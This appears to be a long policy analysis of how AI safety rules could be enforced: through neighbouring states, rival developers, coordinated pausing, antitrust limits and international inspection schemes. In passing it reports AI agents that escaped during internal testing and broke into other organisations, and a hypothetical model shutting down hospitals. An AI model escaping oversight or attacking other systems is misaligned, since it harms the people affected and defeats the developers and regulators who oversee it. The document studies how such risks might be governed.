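With nuclear power, neighbours do face greater danger. The Chernobyl plant stood about 16 kilometres from what is now Belarus, which suffered some of the worst contamination. The Convention on Nuclear Safety therefore provides for consulting countries "in the vicinity" of a planned plant if it is likely to affect them. But contamination from Chernobyl also reached more distant countries, and British authorities restricted the movement of sheep on some Welsh farms until 2012 because of it.

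Most harm from AI spreads through computer networks rather than across a shared border. By October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. A country's exposure depends on how many of its services are online, how well it protects them and how heavily it relies on the model in question. Locally, a data centre's demand for electricity can strain a shared grid, and an attack on the centre can hurt people across the border, but neither danger is a reason to give neighbours a bigger say over what a company trains there. The 2001 draft articles on cross-border harm likewise apply whether or not the two states share a border.

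Neighbours may, however, have more ways to act. A data centre near a border may buy power from the neighbouring country, send its traffic through that country's cables or receive its chips through that country's ports. The neighbour could use any of these to apply pressure, within limits.

- *Power.* A neighbour that cut its exports of electricity would face the same obstacles as a host that cut the power: backup generators and harm to other users.
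- *Cables.* A coastal state can set conditions for cables that enter its territorial sea, but it has much less control over those that only cross its continental shelf. Cutting a data centre's connection would stop it serving foreign customers. It might not stop a training run, which can continue without the outside world once the data is on site.
- *Transit.* Trade rules normally require members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) to let goods pass through. There is an exception for emergencies in international relations, and in 2019 a WTO panel accepted it for Russia's restrictions on Ukrainian transit, but those two countries were close to war. A quarrel about safety tests might not qualify. The transit state can still enforce its own criminal law, as Singapore did in 2025 when it charged three men with fraud over servers that had gone on to Malaysia.

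Lithuania's experience suggests that neighbours may have limited influence. Belarus built a nuclear plant about 50 kilometres from Vilnius over Lithuania's objections. The parties to a treaty on environmental assessment found that Belarus had not complied with some of the treaty's rules, and Lithuania banned imports of the plant's electricity. The plant still started up in 2020. Lithuania could refuse to buy the plant's electricity, but it didn't supply anything the plant needed.

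### The hospitals in D

In the earlier example, a developer from state A trained its model in state B, and the model shut down hospitals in state D. D is an injured state, so it can demand that A and B stop the harm, hand over the logs and pay compensation. Its claim against each state depends on what that state's government knew and did. If A inspected the developer properly and the developer deceived the inspectors, A has probably met its duty, and D has no right to take countermeasures against it, regardless of how many patients died.

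The hospitals could then sue the company in D's courts. This may work better than a fine. Many American courts will not enforce a foreign penalty, but they will enforce an ordinary foreign judgment for damages if the foreign court had jurisdiction and the trial was fair. D's parliament could make such suits easier by making developers liable without proof of intent.

State E borders B and has suffered no harm, but it sells B some of the electricity that the data centre uses. If the contract lets E stop, it can do so without giving a legal reason. If a treaty obliges E to keep supplying, it needs a legal justification for stopping. It can't cut off B to punish A, so it would have to show that B itself had broken a duty, and then establish that an uninjured state may retaliate at all. D has the clearer right to act but may have nothing that B needs. D and E could work together without testing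 the law. D would make the formal claim against B, and E would insist on access for inspectors when its electricity contract next came up for renewal.

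## Should rival developers enforce the rules on each other?

Governments struggle to hire people who can recognise a breach of an AI safety rule, but a frontier developer's rivals already employ them. The rivals' engineers run similar training and tests, so they know which precautions are expensive and which a company in a hurry would skip. The rivals also have a reason to complain, because they are at a disadvantage when a competitor saves time by skipping precautions.

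OpenAI and Anthropic demonstrated this skill in August 2025, when they published the results of safety tests on each other's public models. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*, Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's reasoning models behaved as well as or better than its own, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 showed some worrying behaviour, especially around misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude 4 models held up less well against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The exercise depended on consent, because each company relaxed some safeguards so that the other could test properly. It also didn't cover how either company ran its internal tests, and the agents that escaped in 2026 did so during internal testing.

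A rival needs no permission to test a product that anyone can buy, and it can publish its findings or take them to a regulator. In the United States, the Lanham Act also lets a company sue a competitor whose misleading advertising costs it business. In *POM Wonderful v. Coca-Cola* (2014), the Supreme Court let a juice maker bring such a case over a label, even though food regulators had their own labelling rules. A developer that advertised precautions it didn't take could face a similar suit.

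Rivals can also share data about incidents. The members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, agreed in 2025 to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. Rivals can also refuse service, but this is a weak option against a large competitor. When Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in August 2025 for breaking Anthropic's terms of use, OpenAI carried on with its own models. Anthropic offered to keep access open for safety tests.

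### Suppliers have a stronger hold

A frontier developer can do without a rival's model, but it can't train its own without chips and somewhere to run them. In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon's cloud business suspended the social network Parler for failing to remove violent posts. Parler went offline within two days of Amazon's warning and stayed offline for about five weeks, until it found another host. A frontier developer would have more trouble finding a replacement, because few companies have a large training cluster to spare.

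Companies that supply computing power have strong reasons not to cut off a frontier developer over safety. Frontier developers are among their biggest customers, and some suppliers own part of them. Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI, and Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to its earnings in the first quarter of 2026, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*. Google sells computing power to other developers while competing with them. If Google cut one off over safety, the developer would accuse it of removing a competitor, and outsiders would find it hard to tell who was right.

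Cloud companies also know little about what their customers do. In September 2025 Microsoft withdrew some services from an Israeli military unit over its surveillance of Palestinians, but only after journalists reported on it. Microsoft said it had relied on its own business records and hadn't looked at the customer's data. A chip maker knows even less once it has delivered the chips, and those chips keep working even if it refuses to sell more. Suppliers are therefore better placed to act on a finding that a developer broke the rules than to make that finding, and they would probably wait for a government to order them to act.

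### A plan for pausing together

A developer can also offer to hold back if its competitors do the same. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, turned this into a scheme with five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software flaws or helping to make biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and doesn't release it. The developer does the same with similar models, restricts access to any it has already released, and publishes no related research.
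3. The developer or a third party notifies the other developers, who pause work on similar models too.
4. During the pause, the developer isolates the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes only when the model reaches a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one it failed.

A developer that stops alone loses customers to its competitors, so it is tempted to explain away a bad test result. Under the third step, everyone has to stop, so a developer loses much less by being honest about the result. Unlike a general moratorium, the scheme also leaves developers free to work until a test gives them a reason to stop.

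Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ mainly in who is in charge.

| Version | Who runs the tests | Who checks compliance | Who decides when to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or third parties | Nobody; public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | Auditor | The other developers | Developers together |
| Mutual auditor | Auditor | Auditor | Auditor |
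| Legal requirement | Auditor | Regulator | Regulator |

Rivals enforce the rules only under the pausing agreement, a contract with penalties for breaking it. A developer might pay the penalty and keep training if its next model was valuable enough. The authors think the mutual auditor is more promising because every developer would face the same tests and the auditor would have access to the models. They warn that if each developer hired a different auditor, a lagging developer might try to trigger a pause to catch up.

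The scheme doesn't specify what counts as failing a test or which other models are similar enough to pause, and companies would fight hard over both. The paper also cites a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom agreed that a laboratory should pause if it found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But having laboratories scrutinise each other was one of the least popular ideas in the survey.

### What the companies promised in 2026

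Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed it to pause if its safeguards didn't keep up with its models, regardless of what its competitors did. A new version took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor and Transformer reported that Anthropic had dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Outsiders could do little about this, because a company can rewrite a policy it wrote for itself. Anthropic had softened the policy before. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, it had promised in 2023 to define its next level of safety measures in detail before it reached the current one, but in May 2025 it released a model at the current level without fully doing so. The company replied that it had since revised how the levels worked.

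Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories signed a statement in July 2026 asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026). First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the same sort of access as its employees. Developers in democratic countries would then agree, with government support, on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He argued that every developer should act as if the attack on Hugging Face had happened to it, which is close to the reasoning behind coordinated pausing.

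Anthropic committed only to the first step. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, and Elon Musk replied "Dario is right", according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Neither reply set a limit on training. Later that month, more companies made a looser promise of outside evaluation under the White House Accord.

Anthropic went further on 30 November, when it moved the start of training for its next model from November to January and postponed the general release of some advanced models, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*. It will also try waiting 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

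The delay is hard to check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* observed that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the new one. But the company had mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale in October, where a false statement carries legal risk. A rival deciding whether to slow down too might trust the prospectus more than the essay.

The waiting period is also short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of models might come between the start of runaway self-improvement and dangerous capabilities. Waiting 14 days after each would add a total of 84 days, while the proposed law would add 360 to 540. A single company may find it hard to wait much longer than 14 days if its competitors don't wait. Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation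 by large tech companies as a complete solution" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

OpenAI has little reason to take Anthropic's word that it has paused, but it might believe an outside evaluator who works at Anthropic's offices. Six employees of METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, now have office space and company hardware at Anthropic. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, they can see roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except for customer data, legally privileged material and the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge publicly.

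OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks OpenAI chose well but that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. Apollo, for example, has a team of six for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developer. It can publish unfavourable findings, but not what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. METR's first task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a form of training by trial and error. These studies are useful but limited to chosen subjects, whereas an inspector with an employee's access could investigate any problem they found.

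The developers also choose the evaluators. More than 100 researchers and others signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter holding that an evaluator shouldn't have other significant business with the company it assesses. On the day of the letter, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, with which it already ran a joint business group. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluation work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture may do the work well, but it doesn't meet the letter's condition about other business.

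Evaluators also depend on staff who will talk to them. In October CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees for mishandling sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were actually dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. If colleagues believe the two employees, they may say less in interviews, and evaluators would have trouble noticing what they had left out.

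An evaluator can detect a breach and make it public, but can't order a company to stop. The tests are also unreliable. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it was very difficult to know whether results meant much outside the settings tested.

### When a joint pause breaks competition law

Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in September, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of their subscriptions. According to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own. They still have to prove that the public statements on 12 September amounted to an agreement.

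American law treats companies that act together very differently from companies that act alone. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts weigh the benefits and harms of many agreements but condemn some kinds outright, including a bare agreement between competitors to reduce output. A joint pause could fall into that category. The law firm thinks developers would face less legal risk if they funded safety research together and each chose its own timetable.

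Developers who agree to slow down may not be able to defend the agreement under antitrust law by citing safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was dangerous. The claim that AI developers must agree to slow down because racing is unsafe sounds much the same. David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues instead that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and favour competition, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. No court has ruled on this question for AI.

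A joint refusal to deal is at least as risky. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), dress designers refused to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. The Supreme Court held the boycott unlawful and said it would have been unlawful even if the copying had been illegal. The designers had set up a private system for trying and punishing offenders, which is close to what rival AI developers would be doing. Later decisions are more lenient towards boycotts by companies that don't control something their target needs, but the big chip and cloud suppliers control the computing power that AI developers need. A supplier that acts alone takes less legal risk. Parler accused Amazon of conspiring with Twitter, and a judge refused to order Amazon to restore service to Parler because Parler had shown so little evidence of a conspiracy.

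In the EU, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit "technical development". In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to clean exhaust gases better than the law required. Daimler wasn't fined because it had reported the cartel. The case isn't a close precedent for a joint AI pause, which would be meant to protect people, because the carmakers had held back an improvement to safety and health. An agreement that restricts competition can also be lawful if it brings benefits that consumers share, restricts no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place. A pause by every frontier developer might not meet the last condition.

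*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, who called the request "moat-digging", suspects the companies want protection from new competitors. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, the Justice Department has offered to meet any laboratory with a concrete concern.

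Several forms of official backing already exist, and they protect developers to different degrees:

- *Guidance.* In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause problems. This would help with incident data, but not with a joint pause.
- *A business review letter.* The Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan. The letter doesn't stop customers from suing.
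- *The National Cooperative Research and Production Act.* It guarantees that courts will weigh the benefits of a qualifying research venture, and it limits damages if the partners notify the government. A pause isn't obviously a research venture.
- *The Defense Production Act.* The government can sponsor voluntary agreements for national defence and give the participants a defence against antitrust claims. It used this power for medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic, but it would have to treat the risk from AI as a matter of national defence and supervise the agreement.

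A law requiring each developer to pause would work best, because the companies wouldn't need to agree with each other. They can also lobby for such a law together, since American antitrust law generally protects joint appeals to the government.

### Chemical plants and nuclear reactors

Other industries have tried policing themselves after a disaster. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Later in the decade the American chemical industry's main trade association required its members to join Responsible Care, a programme of codes on pollution, accidents and handling chemicals. In its first years the programme had no compulsory outside audits and no real penalties.

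*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, worked. The study compared members with non-members across about 3,600 American plants belonging to some 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. It measured performance by the toxic releases each plant reported to the government, weighted by toxicity and adjusted for the plant's size and type of business. Dirtier companies were more likely to be members, and members improved more slowly than non-members. The data are imperfect because companies report their own releases, but the study doesn't support the idea that joining made a company cleaner.

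Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), however, estimated in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* that Responsible Care cut the likelihood of an accident by about 69%, using data on 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001. This may be because an explosion can destroy the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. AI developers may likewise do fairly well at making each other guard against theft, because a stolen model costs its owner money. They have less reason to spend heavily on preventing harm to strangers.

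American nuclear operators built a much stronger system after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. That year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams that include engineers from other companies to inspect each plant about every two years. INPO grades the plants and shows the results to the industry's chief executives. The industry's insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums. Each operator also has a direct interest in the others' safety, because federal law makes all of them contribute to compensation if one reactor has a serious accident. The contribution can now exceed $150 million per reactor.

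The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania showed how much INPO depended on a regulator. INPO criticised the plant's management for years with little effect (Rees, 1994, *Hostages of Each Other*). In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then sent the owner a damning assessment, and the owner's top executives left soon afterwards.

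Unplanned automatic shutdowns at a typical American reactor fell from about seven a year in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. Government rules also became stricter in those years, so INPO can't be credited with the whole improvement. Most electricity companies were also regional monopolies when they founded INPO, so they could teach a neighbour to run its reactor better without losing customers. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, and no American regulator has a clear power to shut down a training run because it is unsafe.

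### What a rival gains from a complaint

A developer that reports a competitor may be right about the danger and still be acting out of self-interest. Karpf pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow. If all developers stop at once, the leader keeps its lead. Strict rules also cost a start-up more, relative to its size, than a company with hundreds of safety staff. As AI Central noted, a developer that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model reaches the market. Rivals therefore shouldn't set the thresholds or decide the penalties.

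Rival developers may also complain too little. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents both broke into other organisations in 2026, so either company could expect an accusation in return if it made one. Companies with embarrassing records might leave each other alone, which would be very hard to detect.

A regulator can deal with a complainant's motives by asking for evidence it can check. If a rival claims that a public model gives dangerous help with biological weapons, the EU's AI Office can run the same test itself, so the rival's reasons for reporting hardly matter. A claim about a secret training run is harder to check, because it may rest on rumours or the word of a disgruntled former employee. The regulator would then need the power to demand records, but the rival's engineers could tell it which ones to ask for.

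## Could an international agency or a coalition of states do it better?

An international agency would have no police, courts or customs officers. It could inspect a developer only if the state where the developer works had agreed to let inspectors in, and it would depend on its members to punish anyone. It could, however, offer a finding that many governments accept. When California or the European Union accuses a company, critics can dismiss the charge as politics or protectionism. A government that had helped to appoint the agency's inspectors would find it harder to dismiss their findings that way.

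Proposals differ in how they turn such a finding into pressure.

| | Nuclear-style agency | Certification of states | US–China council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it checks | States that have declared nuclear sites | States' AI laws and regulators | Data centres, chips and researchers |
| Who finds a breach | The agency's board | The certifying body | The council, by consensus |
| Who punishes | UN Security Council | Members, through trade | Members, at the council's request |
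| Who can block punishment | Any of five permanent members | Nobody alone, though a big market can leave | The United States or China |

### Inspectors who report to the Security Council

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors measure uranium and plutonium and compare the results with the state's records. If they find a serious discrepancy, the agency's board can declare the state non-compliant and report it to the UN Security Council. Beyond that, the agency can do little except withdraw technical help. The Security Council can order every UN member to impose sanctions, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto them.

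Iran's case shows the procedure working. In September 2005 the board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by hiding nuclear work for years, and in February 2006 it reported Iran to the Council. Russia and China voted for the report. The Council told Iran to stop enriching uranium, Iran refused, and in December 2006 the Council unanimously imposed sanctions. That was ten months after the referral, but more than four years after an Iranian opposition group revealed the enrichment site at Natanz.

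North Korea expelled the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors in December 2002, and the agency's board reported the country to the UN Security Council the following February. China, North Korea's ally and main trading partner, opposed any action, and it never had to cast a veto because the other members knew it could. When the Council discussed the matter in April 2003, it couldn't agree even on a statement. It imposed no sanctions over the nuclear programme until October 2006, five days after North Korea tested its first bomb.

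Under this model, the United States and China could each block punishment of their own developers. A referral might still work against a project in a country that neither wanted to protect.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a way round the Security Council veto. The Council agreed to lift its sanctions, but if a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could veto that vote, but none could veto the return of sanctions. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September, though Russia and China refused to recognise them. An AI treaty could copy the procedure, but the United States and China would have to agree in advance that others could use it against them. Iran agreed because it was already under sanctions and wanted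 them lifted.

### Certifying the country

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a system that needs no vote in the Security Council. A new International AI Organization would certify countries whose laws meet agreed minimum standards and whose regulators can enforce them. Each country's regulator would continue to license and inspect its own companies. The standards might, for example, require a licence for any model trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, granted after the company or an outside evaluator had assessed the risks.

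Members would penalize an uncertified country by banning imports of goods whose supply chains include its AI, and they could also refuse to sell it chips. In a stronger version, a country would have to write these bans into its own law to be certified. The bans would then apply automatically, and a government that wanted to spare an offender would have to change its law and risk losing its certificate. This is meant to solve a common problem with sanctions, where each government would rather leave the cost to the others.

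A government might join to keep its access to members' markets and chips. It would also have less reason to fear spying, because companies would deal with their own country's regulator, and foreign inspectors wouldn't normally need to enter their laboratories. Countries without enough experts could ask the organization to monitor companies for them.

In the earlier example, state A shielded a developer whose model had shut down hospitals in state D. Under certification, all of A's developers could lose foreign customers as a result. That would be unfair to the careful ones, but it would give them a strong reason to demand that A's government act.

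Customs officers would struggle to apply the import ban. A car designed with help from an uncertified model looks the same as any other car, and Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods. The scheme also excludes military and intelligence projects, and it depends on a few large markets. If one of those markets left, Trager and colleagues warn, others might follow, and the stronger version could shrink to the weaker one or collapse. A United States without a certificate would be an extreme test, since the other members would have to give up American AI that their own companies use every day.

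The proposal draws support from a 2022 review of 224 studies of international treaties, by Steven Hoffman and others. They found that treaties on trade and finance usually achieved their aims while most other kinds didn't, and that enforcement provisions were the only design feature that seemed to help. But countries generally want the trade that a trade treaty brings, and they may be less keen on limits to their AI industry, even if a trade penalty backs them.

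### What safety ratings and grey lists have achieved

Since 1992, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has assessed whether foreign aviation regulators meet the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency. If a regulator fails, its country's airlines can't add flights to the United States, even if their own safety records are excellent.

The time that countries take to regain their rating gives a rough measure of the pressure:

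- India lost its top rating in January 2014, just after its government had approved 75 more inspectors. It regained the rating in April 2015, after 14 months.
- Mexico lost its rating in May 2021 and regained it in September 2023, after 28 months and a change in its aviation law. In the meantime American airlines could add routes between the two countries and Mexican airlines couldn't.
- Thailand lost its rating in December 2015 and regained it only in 2025. Thai Airways had ended its last American route a few weeks before the downgrade, so Thailand had little to lose.

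Thailand responded faster to pressure from nearby countries. ICAO publicly flagged Thailand's safety oversight in June 2015, after Japan and South Korea had already restricted new flights by Thai airlines. Thailand satisfied ICAO by October 2017. An AI certificate would probably work similarly, putting pressure on a country in proportion to how much it sells to the members. But three cases are too few to settle this, and they don't show that the ratings prevented crashes, because fatal accidents are rare and flying became safer in most of the world over the same decades.

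The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989, does something similar for money laundering. It evaluates each country's laws and whether they work in practice, and puts countries with serious weaknesses on a "grey list" while they fix the problems. Banks respond to a grey-listing even though the FATF doesn't ask its members to punish the country, because they expect more checks and more legal risk when they do business there.

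In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold studied 89 developing and emerging economies and found that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP after a country was listed. In 2016, Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki had used data on bank transfers and found that the number of payments into listed countries fell by 7% to 10%, while the number going out didn't change. A fall of 7.6% of GDP is very large for a list with no formal sanctions, and part of it may reflect other problems in the listed countries.

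According to the FATF's own 2022 review, 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations against money laundering, up from 36% in 2012, but they did much worse at making those laws work. A government seeking an AI certificate might likewise pass a good law without hiring anyone who could read a training log. Trager and colleagues would have the organization assess results as well as laws, as the FATF does, but the FATF's experience suggests that assessing results doesn't solve the problem.

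Powerful countries have also fared better with FATF. In 2016 its evaluators gave the United States the lowest possible mark for transparency about who owns companies, yet the country has never been on the grey list. The United Arab Emirates, host of the Stargate data centre, was on the list from March 2022 to February 2024 and tightened its enforcement to get off. Certification would probably work best on countries like the UAE, which depend on foreign business and other countries' approval. It would put much less pressure on the United States, which has authority over most of the leading developers.

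### A council of two

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, published in November 2025, gives the most powerful countries control from the start. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. An executive council, at first consisting only of the United States and China, would oversee a technical body that does the daily work. A complaint would go through these steps:

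1. A member that suspects another notifies it, the council and the head of the technical body. The suspected country must acknowledge this within 36 hours and explain itself within 5 days.
2. If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, the complaining country can ask the council to step in, and can request a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site.
3. The council decides by consensus whether the inspection goes ahead.
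4. If it does, the country where the site is located must open it within 24 hours. Meanwhile officials from a member state may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it.
5. Inspectors whom both countries have approved examine the site and tell the council only what bears on the agreement.
6. If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring or the surrender of chips, call for sanctions, or recommend stronger measures, which in the last resort include force.

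No country would have to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year, unless the council changed the limit.

The draft allows at most six days in total for the explanation and the opening of the site, but sets no deadline for the council to act. If the council acted promptly, inspectors could arrive during a training run lasting several weeks. A day's notice is enough time to copy a model and wipe the logs, but hardly enough to remove tens of thousands of chips from a building under surveillance.

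The council's weak point is its consensus rule, which lets either of its two members refuse an inspection on its own territory or protect a friendly state. The United States could, for instance, block an inspection of an American developer's site in Abu Dhabi, or prevent the council from finding that the developer had violated the agreement.

Scher and colleagues modelled their inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but that treaty has the opposite rule. A member's request for a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's 41-member council vote against it within 12 hours, so the accused country can't stop it alone. Even so, no member requested a challenge inspection in the first 28 years after the convention took effect in 1997. Governments were reluctant to make a formal accusation that might prove wrong or reveal how they had obtained their information.

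The proposal addresses the problem of consensus by having the United States and China each keep their own verification effort. Both would keep using satellites, intercepted communications and other intelligence, and the technical body would have to give both everything it learned, so neither would have to trust the other or the agency. Any declared training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would also need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either side could withhold it.

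This is a reasonable answer for declared data centres, where each power would have its own people on site. It works less well for secret ones, which are the main reason to have challenge inspections. Suppose American satellites found an undeclared data centre in China and Beijing refused an inspection. Washington could treat the refusal as evidence and respond with sanctions, or withdraw from the agreement, but it could do either without a council. The agreement would give it a clearer rule to cite and more data about the declared sites.

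Other members would be in a weaker position. Brazil could request an inspection of an American site, but it has far less intelligence of its own to rely on if the council refuses, and the draft gives it no right to everything the technical body knows. Scher and colleagues defend the council's design because it reflects where power lies, and they expect strong states to join only if doing so serves their interests. They are probably right, since the United States and China would be unlikely to sign a treaty that let Brazil inspect OpenAI or DeepSeek against their governments' wishes. But the agreement would then bind everyone else more tightly than the two countries with the most advanced AI.

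### What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

No international body can inspect a frontier developer without its consent or penalise it for refusing. The UN set up a 40-member scientific panel on AI in 2025, but its job is to assess evidence. After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, the US and China announced a dialogue and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The dialogue is the closest thing to the beginnings of a US–China council. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses the term "super intelligence" for the technology.

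The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng had led a first round of talks in September, with the next confirmed for 27 November. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, Bessent wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and set up the incident channel.

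Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The clearest result on AI was an understanding that no major military operation should start without a human involved, which Bessent described in a television interview afterwards (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that the understanding appeared in no written statement after the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Xi spoke more broadly, calling for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks together and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

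The military understanding doesn't restrict what a developer may train. The incident channel could matter more to enforcement, because a government that hears about an escaped agent early can protect its networks and demand answers. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo said each country would first need a domestic system requiring companies to report serious incidents, and the two countries would then have to agree on which incidents to share. The United States has no such federal requirement, and California didn't apply its own to the attack on Hugging Face. American officials could therefore tell Beijing only what a company had volunteered or what they had discovered themselves.

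The US and China are moving away from cooperation on chips. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in data centres abroad, and China objected. Under Trager and colleagues' proposal, a country would gain access to chips by regulating its developers well. The American controls apply no matter how careful Chinese laboratories are, so they give Beijing no reason to make those laboratories more careful. Trump has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reported. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that the two countries' relationship allows.

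### Can a treaty keep up with the technology?

Even if the political obstacles disappeared, sceptics could argue that any treaty based on computing power will stop working after a few years, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, call the point at which a policy stops being effective its "enforcement breaking point". As the computing power needed for dangerous capabilities falls, more people can break the agreement and inspectors have more places to watch.

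The numbers in the draft by Scher and colleagues show how quickly this could happen. It would leave clusters of up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips unmonitored. Running at half their maximum speed, 16 H100s perform about 7.9 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, so a run at the banned level would take them about four years:

10²⁴ ÷ (7.9 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.27 × 10⁸ seconds ≈ 4 years

By one estimate, the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, it would fall about a hundredfold in 4.2 years, and the same 16 chips could then train an equally capable model in 15 days. The chips cost around $500,000 in 2025, which thousands of companies could afford. A government that kept its promise might then fall behind a rival, or even a private group, that had trained in secret.

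The threefold fall in computing requirements comes from research, which an agreement can also restrict. The draft would ban work that makes training more efficient. It includes an estimate that the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogues 28 ways governments could check compliance. But Scher and colleagues concede that a handful of researchers using ordinary computers might escape notice. A research ban would probably slow the fall in computing requirements without stopping it, and the sooner the ban started, the more computing a violator would still need.

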